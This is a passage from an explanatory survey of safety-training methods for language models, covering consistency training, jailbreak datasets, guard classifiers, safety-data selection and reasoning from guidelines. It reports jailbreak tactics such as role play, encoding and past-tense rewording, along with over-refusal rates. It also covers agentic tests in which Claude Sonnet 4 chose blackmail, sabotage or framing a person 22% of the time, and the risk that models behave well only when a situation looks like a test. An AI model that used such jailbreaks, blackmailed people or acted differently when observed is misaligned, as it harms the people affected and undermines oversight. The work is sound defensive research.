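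### Consistency training

A model that refuses a plain request but answers a disguised version of it can already produce the right response. Consistency training teaches the model to respond to the disguised version as it does to the plain one, so nobody has to write a refusal.

The simplest version is a kind of supervised fine-tuning. The developer records the model's answer to each plain request once, then trains the model to give that answer to the disguised request. A second version matches the model's activations on the words the two prompts share, instead of matching the answers. It requires access to the model's internals and enough shared wording. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second version does not consistently beat the first.

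Their own version has the model learn from answers that it writes during training, which is what "on-policy" means. It starts with two copies of the model. The student, which training will change, sees the disguised request x̃ and writes an answer. The teacher, which stays frozen, sees the plain request x and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's answer. For token yₜ, the difference is

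δₜ = log π_student(yₜ | x̃, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability that each model gives to the token. Training reduces δ on average over the student's own answers, a quantity known as the reverse KL divergence.

Suppose the student opens with a word of agreement that it assigns a probability of 0.6 and the teacher assigns 0.001. Then δ = log(0.6 ÷ 0.001) ≈ 6.4, and training makes that word much less likely. If the student instead opens with a refusal that it assigns 0.3 and the teacher assigns 0.9, δ is about −1.1, and training makes the refusal more likely.

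The teacher's predictions also depend on what the student has written so far. Once the student has started a harmful answer, the teacher may assign fairly high probability to the rest of it, for the reasons given under shallow alignment. Most of the correction could therefore fall on the first few tokens, which would leave the model open to attacks that insert text partway through an answer.

Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 pairs of harmful requests and role-play jailbreaks, taken mostly from the *Rapid Response* data, and tested them on 100 other requests. The original models failed against fixed jailbreaks 32% to 38% of the time. Supervised and on-policy training both reduced this to 4% or less, so the two methods differed little on this test.

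A harder test used a separate attacker for each model, trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded when that model gave harmful answers. Each attacker then had up to 40 attempts at each of 83 new requests. The table gives the attackers' success rates, along with the models' scores on difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond), mathematics problems (MATH-500) and a test of following precise instructions (IFEval).

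| Model | Training | Attack success | Science | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| | Supervised | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| | On-policy | 0.0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| | Supervised | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| | On-policy | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
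| | Supervised | 0.0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| | On-policy | 0.0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

The on-policy version stopped nearly every attack, including attacks adapted to it. The supervised version also reduced attack success to 0% on GPT-OSS-20B, but the model could hardly answer anything afterwards, so its safety score is meaningless. A model that refuses everything has the same problem, so developers should test general abilities as well as over-refusal after a repair.

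The on-policy version reduced capabilities too much for the loss to be called minimal, as Han and colleagues do. Qwen3-8B lost about 20 points in both science and mathematics, and all three models lost between 8 and 16 points in following instructions. The comparison with supervised training may also be somewhat unfair, because the supervised runs used a learning rate ten times as high, which could explain part of the damage to those models' general abilities. A developer would want to see both methods at their best settings before attributing the difference to on-policy training.

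All the jailbreaks in training were role-play scenarios, and the attacker started from examples of the same kind. The near-perfect results therefore apply to new requests and new role-play scenarios, but may not extend to encoded or translated requests.

The method did reduce another problem, sycophancy. In a separate experiment, Han and colleagues paired multiple-choice questions with versions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. On average, the models chose the suggested answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after supervised training and 8.1% after on-policy training.

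### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What the developer needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Adding refusals | Harmful requests in the new form, harmless ones in the same form, and many ordinary conversations | The next attack is too unlike the examples, or the model starts refusing the form itself |
| Rapid response | A way to notice jailbreaks, a generator that writes faithful variants, and a guard model | A single harmful answer does serious damage, or attackers can run the model without the guard |
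| Consistency training | Pairs of plain and disguised requests, and a model that refuses the plain ones | The model also answers the plain request, or the added context ought to change the answer |

The results for plain requests in the test grid help narrow the choice. If a model answers a harmful request even when it is asked plainly, consistency training has no correct response to copy, and the developer needs new refusals. If the model fails only when the request is disguised, consistency training is an option. It would need some adjustment for translated requests, because a teacher given the request in English will favour an English answer, and the training would then penalise a good refusal in Telugu.

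Consistency training also teaches a model to ignore whatever the disguise added. The model should ignore a fictional frame around a request for a working phishing message, but not when a novelist wants a scene in which a character falls for one. Training on pairs of harmless requests, with and without the same kind of frame, could help the model tell these cases apart.

Training time may determine which method a small team chooses. For the three jailbreak experiments, Han and colleagues report about 0.3 hours of supervised training and 16 hours of on-policy training. Rapid response leaves the main model unchanged, so a developer can withdraw the update if it blocks too many harmless prompts, but the gap in the main model remains. A developer could update the guard model first, then check the same variants and use them to train the main model later.

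## Choosing and combining data for broad coverage

The repairs in the previous section all start from a known failure. To protect a model against undiscovered failures, a developer needs training data that vary in many ways at once, so that the model learns to judge what the user is asking for rather than how the request looks. The developer can generate such data or select them from existing collections.

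### Crossing harm with form

*WildJailbreak* is a public set of about 262,000 synthetic prompts with answers. Each prompt is either harmful or harmless, and either plain or written in the style of a jailbreak ("adversarial"), and the set includes all four combinations.

| | Harmful, with a refusal | Harmless, with a helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50,050 direct requests | 50,050 requests that sound harmful |
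| Adversarial | 82,728 disguised requests | 78,706 requests that look like jailbreaks |

For the dataset in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), GPT-4 wrote the plain prompts and extracted jailbreak tactics from about 17,000 prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. Grouping similar tactics left about 5,700 distinct ones. Language models then rewrote the plain prompts, applying two to seven randomly chosen tactics to each harmful prompt. Filters removed any rewrites of harmful prompts that were off topic or no longer harmful.

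The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples plus different parts of *WildJailbreak* to see what each quarter contributes. The first three columns below give attack success rates, and the last gives the share of harmless adversarial prompts the model refused.

| Safety data | Plain requests | *WildJailbreak* test prompts | Jailbreaks from another source | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
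| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| Adversarial harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |
| All four quarters | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

Plain examples did little to prevent jailbreaks, and adversarial examples did not protect against many plain harmful requests. Without harmless examples in its training data, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Several of the repairs in the previous section were never tested for this side effect.

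Adding harmless examples also made the model safer against jailbreaks from another source, cutting attack success from 36.7% with only harmful data to 14.0% with all four quarters. This may be because a model trained on both kinds can't use a jailbreak's style as a cue for refusing, so it has to learn to recognise the harm. The 14.0% is a better guide to unfamiliar attacks than the 1.7%, because the same process generated the *WildJailbreak* training and test prompts.

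### Wording, intent and tactic

*WildJailbreak* mainly divides requests by whether they are harmful or benign and whether they are direct or adversarial. In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) instead measure how much requests vary in wording, intended harm and jailbreak tactic. They found that existing safety datasets concentrated on a few kinds of harm, such as violent crime, and often contained few jailbreaks.

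The process starts with 14 kinds of harm. A language model without safety training invents scenarios for each kind, then characters who might appear in them, such as a hacker or a cunning politician. It also invents people connected to those characters, with the aim of covering harms outside the original list. Finally, it writes harmful requests in each character's voice. Filters remove harmless and repetitive requests, and GPT-4o Mini writes safe answers to the rest.

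This produced 26,311 examples, called TRIDENT-Core. For a second set of 18,773 examples, TRIDENT-Edge, Wu and colleagues applied six jailbreak methods, including encoding, translation and rewriting in the past tense. They used a disguised request only if Llama 3.1 8B did not refuse it.

They tested each dimension by reducing its variety while trying to keep the others constant:

- **Wording.** Without safety training, Llama 3.1 8B had an average attack success rate of 27% across seven tests. Training on 3,000 requests with simplified or similar wording reduced this to 19%, and training on 3,000 with varied wording reduced it to 12%.
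- **Intent.** Training on only two of the 14 kinds of harm also made the model safer on the others, but less so than training on all 14.
- **Tactic.** On a different set of seven tests, the untrained model averaged 37%. Training on one jailbreak method left 20% or 24%, depending on the method, while training on the mixture left 10%.

These rates count only answers with the highest of five harm scores, so they would be higher under a less strict definition of success.

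The result for tactics overstates how well the mixture handles new attacks. The mixture's largest advantage was on requests rewritten for a persona, where attacks succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 49% after training on past-tense requests alone. But persona rewriting was one of the six methods in the mixture. On two outside collections of jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 20% and 19% of the time after training on the mixture, compared with 24% to 30% after training on single methods. The mixture's disguised requests had also all succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B, so their difficulty may account for part of the benefit. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that new jailbreak methods will probably fall outside the set.

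### Data from a written policy

A developer can also start from a written list of what a model may and may not help with. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used such a list, which they call a constitution, to train guard models that screen a chat model's inputs and outputs. For chemical weapons, the constitution forbids help with tasks such as purifying restricted chemicals but allows explanations of high-school chemistry.

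They generate the training data in four steps:

1. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes requests for every category on the list, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removes any answers that turned out to be refusals.
3. Transformations such as translation, paraphrase and jailbreak techniques, alone or in combination, produce more versions of each example.
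4. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks writes new attacks, including long and multi-turn ones.

The allowed categories matter because they supply harmless examples close to the boundary. Paid testers spent more than 3,000 estimated hours attacking a first version of the guard models, and none found a jailbreak that worked on nearly all the target questions. But that version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude. For a later version, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of allowed content, changed the thresholds and added transformations. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, its refusal rate was only 0.38 percentage points higher than that of the chat model alone, though the increase was larger for questions about chemistry.

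Sharma and colleagues tested the later version on 5,681 jailbreak attempts built from techniques and transformations that they had left out of the augmentation step. The guarded system blocked more than 95% of these attempts, compared with 14% for the chat model alone. This is good evidence that the training carried over to unfamiliar forms. The result may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers set the guard models' thresholds using the wider collection that included these attempts. All the attempts also targeted ten questions about chemical weapons, and covering many forms of a few related harms is easier than covering every harm that a general assistant might meet.

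A written policy makes missing categories easier to find, since someone can read the list and add to it. But the policy describes content, so the transformations still have to vary the form. In further tests, guard models generally caught more attacks as Sharma and colleagues added training data and more kinds of transformation.

### Recombining known tactics

New jailbreaks often reuse parts of old ones, so training on many combinations of known tactics might protect against attacks that nobody has written yet. *WildJailbreak* samples these combinations at random. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, instead had one model search for combinations that work while another learned to refuse them.

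Wang and colleagues trained an attacker model and a defender model over two rounds. GPT-4o first extracted strategies from ten research papers on jailbreaks. The attacker applied these strategies to harmful requests and used its failed attempts to revise its approach. The researchers then trained it on its successful attacks. They trained the defender, which already resisted most known jailbreaks, on refusals of the prompts that had jailbroken it, along with 20,000 ordinary conversations.

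Given eight attempts at each new request, the trained attacker succeeded on 73% of requests before the defender's first update and 4% afterwards. Further training raised the attacker's rate to 9%, and the defender's second update lowered it to 7%. The attacker's methods also changed, with fiction and role play falling from about a quarter of its successful strategies in the first round to less than 5% in the second.

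Wang and colleagues then tried five attacks that were not in the ten papers. Average attack success fell from 20.75% to 7.85%. Three of the attacks had never worked on the original defender, and a fourth fell from 3.75% to 1.25%. The fifth accounted for almost all of the improvement, falling from 100% to 38%, mostly in the second round. That result depends on the judge, because the 100% came from a rule-based judge, while a language-model judge rated most of the original defender's answers as safe.

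The experiment therefore gives some evidence of protection against unfamiliar attacks, but it doesn't test protection against future ones. Two of the left-out attacks date from 2019 and 2020, earlier than the attacks in the ten papers. A stricter test would be to train only on attacks published before a certain date and measure success on those published later.

The training lowered some scores even though the average across 11 general tests stayed at about 56%. School mathematics fell from 75% to 68% and following instructions fell from 60% to 54%, while one coding score rose from 29% to 43%.

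### Selecting from existing data

Publicly available safety datasets already contain hundreds of thousands of examples, so a developer may need only a good way to choose among them. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, distinguishes redundancy, where examples repeat one another, from a lack of diversity. Removing duplicates fixes redundancy but can't add missing kinds of requests.

Random sampling is the simplest method and the baseline that any other method should beat. It preserves the collection's proportions, so it also keeps the collection's errors and overrepresented harms.

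Embedding methods turn each example into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A developer can group similar examples and choose some from each group, which spreads the selection over many topics. However, a topic-based embedding may put a plain request and its disguised version in the same group. Choosing the example nearest each group's centre also favours typical requests, although unusual ones may be more useful for finding gaps.

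Quality scores come from a language model that rates each example. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) describes two selections made this way. AlpaGasus used ChatGPT to reduce 52,000 general examples to 9,000, and STAR-1 kept the 1,000 safety examples that GPT-4o scored highest. Filtering by quality can remove wrong or confused answers, but it doesn't ensure broad coverage, because a thousand excellent refusals of the same request would all score well.

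Gradient similarity measures whether training on one example would help with another. For a candidate example c and a target example t, it is

similarity = (∇L(c) · ∇L(t)) ÷ (‖∇L(c)‖ ‖∇L(t)‖)

where L is the training loss. If the similarity is positive, a small training step on c should also reduce the loss on t. Li and colleagues point out that methods of this kind, such as LESS, require new scores for each new model. They also need target examples, which makes them better suited to a known gap than to an unknown one.

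### DataRx

Fine-tuning a safe model for a task such as mathematics or translation often weakens its refusals. Mixing safety examples into the task data can help, but examples that the model already handles well may add little. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) selects safety examples by comparing the refusal given in the data set with the answer the model would already give.

In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues divided harmful requests into those that a model refused and those that it answered unsafely. They paired every request with the same refusal, so the two training sets differed only in their requests. For all three models tested, training on the requests that the model had answered unsafely led to lower attack success than training on those it had refused.

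DataRx replaces this division with a continuous score. It first records a model's activations for 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 with harmful answers, then averages each group at every layer to get two centres, C_refuse and C_comply. For any request x with answer y, the refusal score is

R(x, y) = average over layers of [cos(h, C_refuse) − cos(h, C_comply)]

where h is the activation at the final token and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction. The value of a safety example is then

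value = R(x, recommended answer) − R(x, model's own answer)

For a question about defacing Mount Rushmore, the recommended refusal scored 0.140 and the model's own answer scored −0.100, so the example's value was the difference, 0.240. For a question about robbing the Louvre, the recommended refusal scored 0.148 and the model's own answer scored 0.172. The example's value was −0.024 because the model's answer was already a stronger refusal than the recommended one. DataRx ranks all the examples and keeps those with the highest values.

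The score may partly reflect style. The model's answer about Mount Rushmore called the question intriguing but also said defacing the monument was illegal and a bad idea. An example can therefore rank highly because the model's answer was less blunt than the recommended one, even if it was fairly safe.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on seven tasks, adding one safety example for every 100 task examples, or roughly 70 to 100 in total. The safety examples came from BeaverTails, a large set of questions and answers with human safety labels, or from Aegis, another public set. The table gives average attack success over the seven tasks and three sets of harmful requests.

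| Safety examples | Llama 3 8B, BeaverTails | Llama 3 8B, Aegis | Mistral 7B, BeaverTails | Mistral 7B, Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.24% | 20.24% | 78.75% | 78.75% |
| Random | 59.23% | 7.50% | 88.31% | 37.77% |
| Longest answers | 50.19% | 53.74% | 86.44% | 83.11% |
| Refusals balanced by type of harm | 27.89% | 6.04% | 71.72% | 32.90% |
| Refusals nearest the centre of each type, by embedding | 31.13% | 6.81% | 69.43% | 32.65% |
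| DataRx | 13.70% | 4.31% | 62.43% | 29.96% |

On BeaverTails, DataRx reduced Llama 3's attack success rate to 13.70%, compared with 59.23% for random mixing. Results for Qwen 2.5 7B were similar, at 12.29% and 50.08%. Random mixing was much worse than adding no safety data. BeaverTails contains harmful answers as well as safe ones, so a random sample can teach a model to comply with harmful requests. DataRx considers only harmful requests paired with refusals, which excludes the harmful answers before ranking starts.

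The two methods that select only refusals are fairer comparisons. On Llama 3, DataRx's advantage over the one that balances refusals by type of harm shrinks to about 14 points on BeaverTails and less than two on Aegis. A random sample of refusals would have been the most useful baseline, but the comparison doesn't include one.

A separate test of the ranking suggests that considering the model's own answer helps. With 100 examples from BeaverTails, ranking only by the strength of the recommended refusal left Llama 3 at 6.74%, while ranking by the difference left it at 3.22%. The size of the benefit is less certain, partly because the paper reports the same result as 13.70% in its main results and 17.19% elsewhere. The tests also used mostly direct requests, so they are stronger evidence that the model keeps its existing refusals than that it resists a wider range of jailbreaks.

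### How much safety data is enough?

The DataRx results suggest that fewer than a hundred well-chosen examples can preserve much of a model's existing safety. Teaching a base model to refuse probably takes more. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, adding 2,000 safety examples to 150,000 general ones brought a large improvement, but the model needed up to 60,000 safety examples to respond appropriately to more than 95% of harmful and harmless prompts.

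Li and colleagues compared whole data sets with random samples of 2,400 examples. They trained two models on each and tested them on six sets of harmful requests and five sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Training data | Unsafe answers, Llama 3.1 8B | Over-refusal, Llama 3.1 8B | Unsafe answers, Qwen3.5 9B | Over-refusal, Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge, 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.0% | 5.1% | 35.4% |
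| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% | 2.8% | 40.3% |
| *WildJailbreak*, 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% | 10.2% | 33.2% |
| *WildJailbreak*, all 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% | 10.1% | 28.5% |

The small samples achieved much of the safety of the full sets, and on Qwen3.5 the other 260,000 *WildJailbreak* examples made almost no difference to safety. They also cost far less to use. Li and colleagues needed about one GPU-hour to train on 2,400 examples and 289 to train on all of *WildJailbreak*. (Their own 2,400-example set, *Less is Safer*, relies on a sparse autoencoder, which the section on internal features covers.)

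More safety data can raise over-refusal, but this seems to depend on what the data contain. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Bianchi and colleagues that over-refusal increased beyond about 2,000 safety examples. That dataset had no harmless prompts that look harmful. TRIDENT also lacks such prompts, and training on all of TRIDENT-Edge raised over-refusal on Qwen3.5. WildJailbreak includes them, and training on all of it lowered over-refusal on both models. However, training on TRIDENT-Edge led to far fewer unsafe answers than training on WildJailbreak. The over-refusal tests use deliberately difficult prompts, so the rates in ordinary use should be much lower.

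A sensible approach is to start with a few thousand varied examples, including harmless ones in every unusual form, and add more only while results improve on prompts from other sources. In DataRx's tests with mathematics data, raising the share of Aegis examples above a small amount sometimes increased attack success, and safety improvements generally came with more over-refusal.

### Which dimensions matter?

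All these methods assume that someone can identify the kinds of variety that matter. This is a serious weakness because text has no obvious set of dimensions along which to vary examples, and the chosen dimensions may not include the one that causes the next failure. Combinations also multiply quickly, as in the test grid. Ten dimensions with ten settings each give 10 billion cells, and a dataset the size of *WildJailbreak* could fill at most 0.003% of them.

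One reply is that a model doesn't need an example in every cell if what it learns in one carries over to others. TRIDENT's results for intent support this, since training on two kinds of harm helped with the rest. But learning doesn't always carry over well. Plain examples in *WildJailbreak* did little against adversarial prompts, and in the MOOD experiments variety helped with only some unfamiliar failures. Developers therefore have to measure which differences a model generalises across and focus their examples on the others.

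The dimensions to cover can also be found in data. *WildJailbreak* identified 35 tactics by hand and found thousands more in chat logs. The users' prompts contained about six tactics each, compared with about two in the earlier public safety datasets it examined. Logs can reveal tactics that researchers would not have invented, but not those for newly added tools or languages.

A developer could also use the dimensions that the model has learned. DataRx does this in a limited way, with a single contrast between refusing and complying. The model may have learned distinctions that a human designer would overlook, but it may also lack the one that matters, like the image classifier that never learned to separate cats from dogs. It may also have learned a distinction it doesn't need. For example, it could represent honesty in general and honesty when someone is checking as different things, and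 the training data may not determine which of them it learns to follow.

Relying on elaborate synthetic scenarios is risky because, if every unusual example looks artificial, a model could learn to behave well only when its situation looks like a test. Including prompts from real use may reduce this risk, as may varying details that should not affect the model's decision, such as names, length, setting and writing style.

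## What the training examples should teach

A training set needs well-chosen answers as well as varied prompts, because a model can learn different things from the same harmful request depending on the answer paired with it. To compare kinds of answer fairly, a developer has to keep the prompts fixed and change only the answers.

### Four ways to answer one request

Suppose a user asks how to read a flatmate's messages without her finding out. The training example could use any of these answers:

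| Format | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Stock refusal | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. |
| Refusal with reasons | I won't help with this, because reading someone's messages in secret invades her privacy and may be illegal. |
| Reasoning from guidelines, then an answer | *Reasoning:* The user wants to read another adult's messages without her consent. The privacy guideline rules out secret monitoring, and nothing here suggests an exception. *Answer:* I can't help you read her messages. |
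| Partial answer | I can't help you read her messages in secret. If something she has done is worrying you, I can help you plan how to raise it with her. |

A stock refusal is the easiest response to write and check. But it fits any harmful request, so a model can learn to produce it from whatever the training requests have in common. Most of what a model learns from it is also in the first few tokens, a problem called shallow alignment.

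A refusal that gives reasons has to explain what is wrong with the particular request. In the experiment with reworded refusals described earlier, models trained on the explanation alone answered more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones than models that also learned a refusal phrase. But a model writes from left to right, so reasons that come after a refusal can't affect the decision to refuse.

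Putting the reasoning first changes that. If x is the request, T the reasoning and y the final answer, the training loss splits into two parts:

−log p(T, y | x) = −log p(T | x) − log p(y | x, T)

The first part trains the model to assess the request, and the second trains it to give an answer that follows from the assessment. The assessment makes the output longer for every request, including harmless ones.

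Partial answers suit requests that have a harmless part or a legitimate need behind them. They are the hardest to write, because someone must decide where the harmless part ends, and they are hard to grade. The grading rule in *SpecAlign* (2026) counts deflection as a refusal, but not a substantive answer with a brief safety note. By that rule, the partial answer in the table would probably count as a refusal because it offers help with a different question, and that grade is right when the original question was harmless.

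### Reasoning from guidelines

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, compared refusals with reasoning on the same harmful requests. They call their method Safety Reasoning with Guidelines, and it produces training examples in three steps:

1. GPT-4o receives each harmful request with a set of guidelines. These tell it to reason step by step, reflect on its progress, score the safety of its reasoning from 0 to 1, and base its final answer on the score.
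2. One model checks that the reasoning follows the guidelines, and a guard model checks that the answer is a refusal. Examples that fail either check are dropped.
3. The guidelines are removed from the prompt, and the model learns to produce the reasoning and the answer from the request alone.

The third step is known as context distillation. Users of the finished model see only the final answer.

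Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 base models on 5,000 plainly worded harmful requests and 30,000 ordinary ones, then tested them on kinds of jailbreak that were not in the training data. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack | 8B, refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, refusals | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain requests) | 3.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks collected from users | 45.5% | 4.0% | 70.0% | 4.0% |
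| Role play involving a cipher | 58.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| Questions about the past | 50.0% | 17.0% | 40.0% | 19.0% |
| Persuasive arguments | 92.0% | 44.0% | 72.0% | 38.0% |
| Prompts refined by an attacker model | 96.0% | 68.0% | 94.0% | 58.0% |

Refusal training was enough for plain requests but generalized poorly to the jailbreaks. Reasoning reduced the average success rate of the five unfamiliar attacks from 68% to 27% for the smaller model and from 74% to 24% for the larger one. It helped least against persuasion and the attacker model, which adapt the content of a request as well as its form.

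Training on more refusals did not help much. Wang and colleagues tried four attacks with both a small and a large training set. Increasing the refusals from 800 to 5,000 raised the 8B model's average attack success on these from 58% to 61% and lowered the 70B model's from 77% to 69%. When the training examples included reasoning, the larger set lowered the average from 24% to 16% for the 8B model and from 33% to 15% for the 70B model. But the larger set also had a smaller share of harmful requests (14%, compared with 24%), which may have limited the refusal-trained models' improvement.

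Wang and colleagues argue that refusal-trained models have the knowledge to resist these attacks but fail to use it. When they sampled 64 answers from the 8B model and kept the best one, the attack success rate fell from 45.5% to 5.0% for the users' jailbreaks and from 92% to 32% for persuasion. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that refused at random 5% of the time would refuse at least once in 64 attempts about 96% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 0.96). Also, an attacker who samples repeatedly will keep the most harmful answer, not the safest.

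To explain why the knowledge goes unused, they borrow a bound from the theory of domain adaptation:

ε_test ≤ ε_train + d(p_train, p_test) + λ

Here ε is the error rate (attack success, in this case), d measures how differently the model represents the training and test inputs, and λ is an error that training can't remove. On a plot of the refusal-trained model's activations, jailbreaks overlapped with ordinary helpful requests. In the reasoning-trained model, most jailbreaks lay near the plain harmful requests. Wang and colleagues conclude that the refusal-trained model relies on superficial cues because direct refusals are so easy to learn. The plot is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

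Some forms of reasoning helped more than others. In a smaller experiment, users' jailbreaks succeeded 31.5% of the time after training on refusals, and still succeeded 30.0% of the time after training on step-by-step reasoning alone. Adding reflection and a safety score lowered the rate to 11.0%, and requiring the answer to follow from the score lowered it to 4.5%. Without that requirement, one model gave its own draft a safety score of zero and then wrote the harmful answer anyway. Examples therefore need to show the decision following from the safety assessment, not just include both.

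A reasoning model can also use guidelines added later. After seeing that many of the attacker model's successes relied on invented roles, the researchers added a guideline about roles to the prompt. Attack success fell from 68% to 14% for the 8B reasoning model but stayed at 96% for the refusal-trained one. The researchers had already seen the attack when they added the guideline, so this is better evidence that failures can be repaired quickly than that the model generalizes.

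Models trained on reasoning had slightly higher average scores for coding, mathematics and tool use than models trained on refusals. However, the main results do not include over-refusal, and for harmful requests the safety filter kept only refusals. Two methods that train a model's activations directly did better than reasoning on the hardest attacks. When the starting model was Llama 3 8B Instruct, persuasion attacks succeeded 2% to 4% of the time with these methods, compared with 26% with reasoning.

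### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI had already used a similar approach for its o-series reasoning models. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes teaching a model the text of safety policies and training it to reason about them before it answers. A reasoning model first writes examples with the relevant policy in its prompt. SFT on those examples, followed by reinforcement learning, then teaches the model to recall the policy when it isn't in the prompt. The paper reports more resistance to jailbreaks, less over-refusal and better generalization to OOD inputs, without training on human-written reasoning.

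Later tests suggest that reasoning ability alone does not make a model robust. *STAIR* (2025), which proposes a competing method, rated several open reasoning models on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 0.88 on plain harmful requests but only 0.32 when an attacker model refined them. Deliberative alignment raised the score of a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model from 0.56 to 0.98 on plain requests and from 0.30 to 0.58 under attack. It raised OpenO1's score from 0.68 to 0.90 on plain requests and from 0.34 to 0.38 under attack. Most of the benefit was on plain requests, where ordinary refusal training already works well.

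Results from these open models are weak evidence of what a large developer can achieve with the same idea. But the past-tense attack also worked on o1-mini and o1-preview, two early models in OpenAI's own series. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes some of the remaining unsafe behaviour to the base model. It also found that larger teacher models wrote fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, so the choice of teacher affects the training data.

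The reasoning may not need to be elaborate. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites an experiment in which simple reasoning processes gave comparable safety. Simple reasoning would take fewer resources to produce, though a short assessment gives reviewers less to check.

Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how a model decides. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model could learn to write a good safety assessment but decide on some other basis, so developers should judge this kind of training by the model's answers as well as its written reasoning.

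### Advice about ethical dilemmas

The experiments so far in this section concern requests from users. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's models behave as agents. The main test places a model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this 22% of the time.

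They first trained it on new dilemmas very similar to the test, and in every example the assistant avoided the unethical option. They then produced a second set of answers by temporarily adding instructions about values such as honesty and respect for rules, which led the assistant to discuss its ethical reasons more often. In a third data set, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the assistant has no tools and takes no action.

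| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions and more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same method with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The first two training sets in the table show the same decision, so the difference in their results supports the view that explanations teach more than actions alone. The explanations appeared in the visible answer because the researchers had turned off the model's hidden reasoning.

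The advice data matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text. On a broader automated audit, the model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, while training on the similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Training on examples close to a test can therefore leave the wider problem in place while making the test useless for detecting it.

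The quality of the answers mattered at least as much to the success of the advice data as its unusual subject matter. In the last step of writing each example, Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, and rewrote the answer to fit. Without this step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly better than with no training. Skipping an earlier step that improved the prompts raised the rate only to 2%, which is within the margin of error. The dilemmas similar to the test did not go through the same rewriting, so comparing them with the advice data does not isolate the effect of moving further from the test.

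Kutasov and colleagues think the original failures came mainly from a gap in the safety training data. Nearly all the safety data Anthropic used to train the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. When acting as an agent, the model seems to have fallen back on expectations from pretraining, where stories about AI often go badly. It misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

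They tried two other ways of closing the gap. In the first, they added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to existing safety tasks in reinforcement learning. Scores on the dilemmas improved faster, even though the user's request stayed the same and the tools were never useful. In the second, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AI, followed by a small amount of chat training. With a large, well-made set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In separate experiments, the benefits of constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. The documents taught the constitution's content better than the same information in chat form.

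The experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models and Anthropic's own training methods. Kutasov and colleagues can't fully explain why the documents work, and they can't rule out dangerous situations that their tests miss.

### Why the same training can carry over and still fall short

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This and *Teaching Claude Why* can both be true, though they may seem to conflict.

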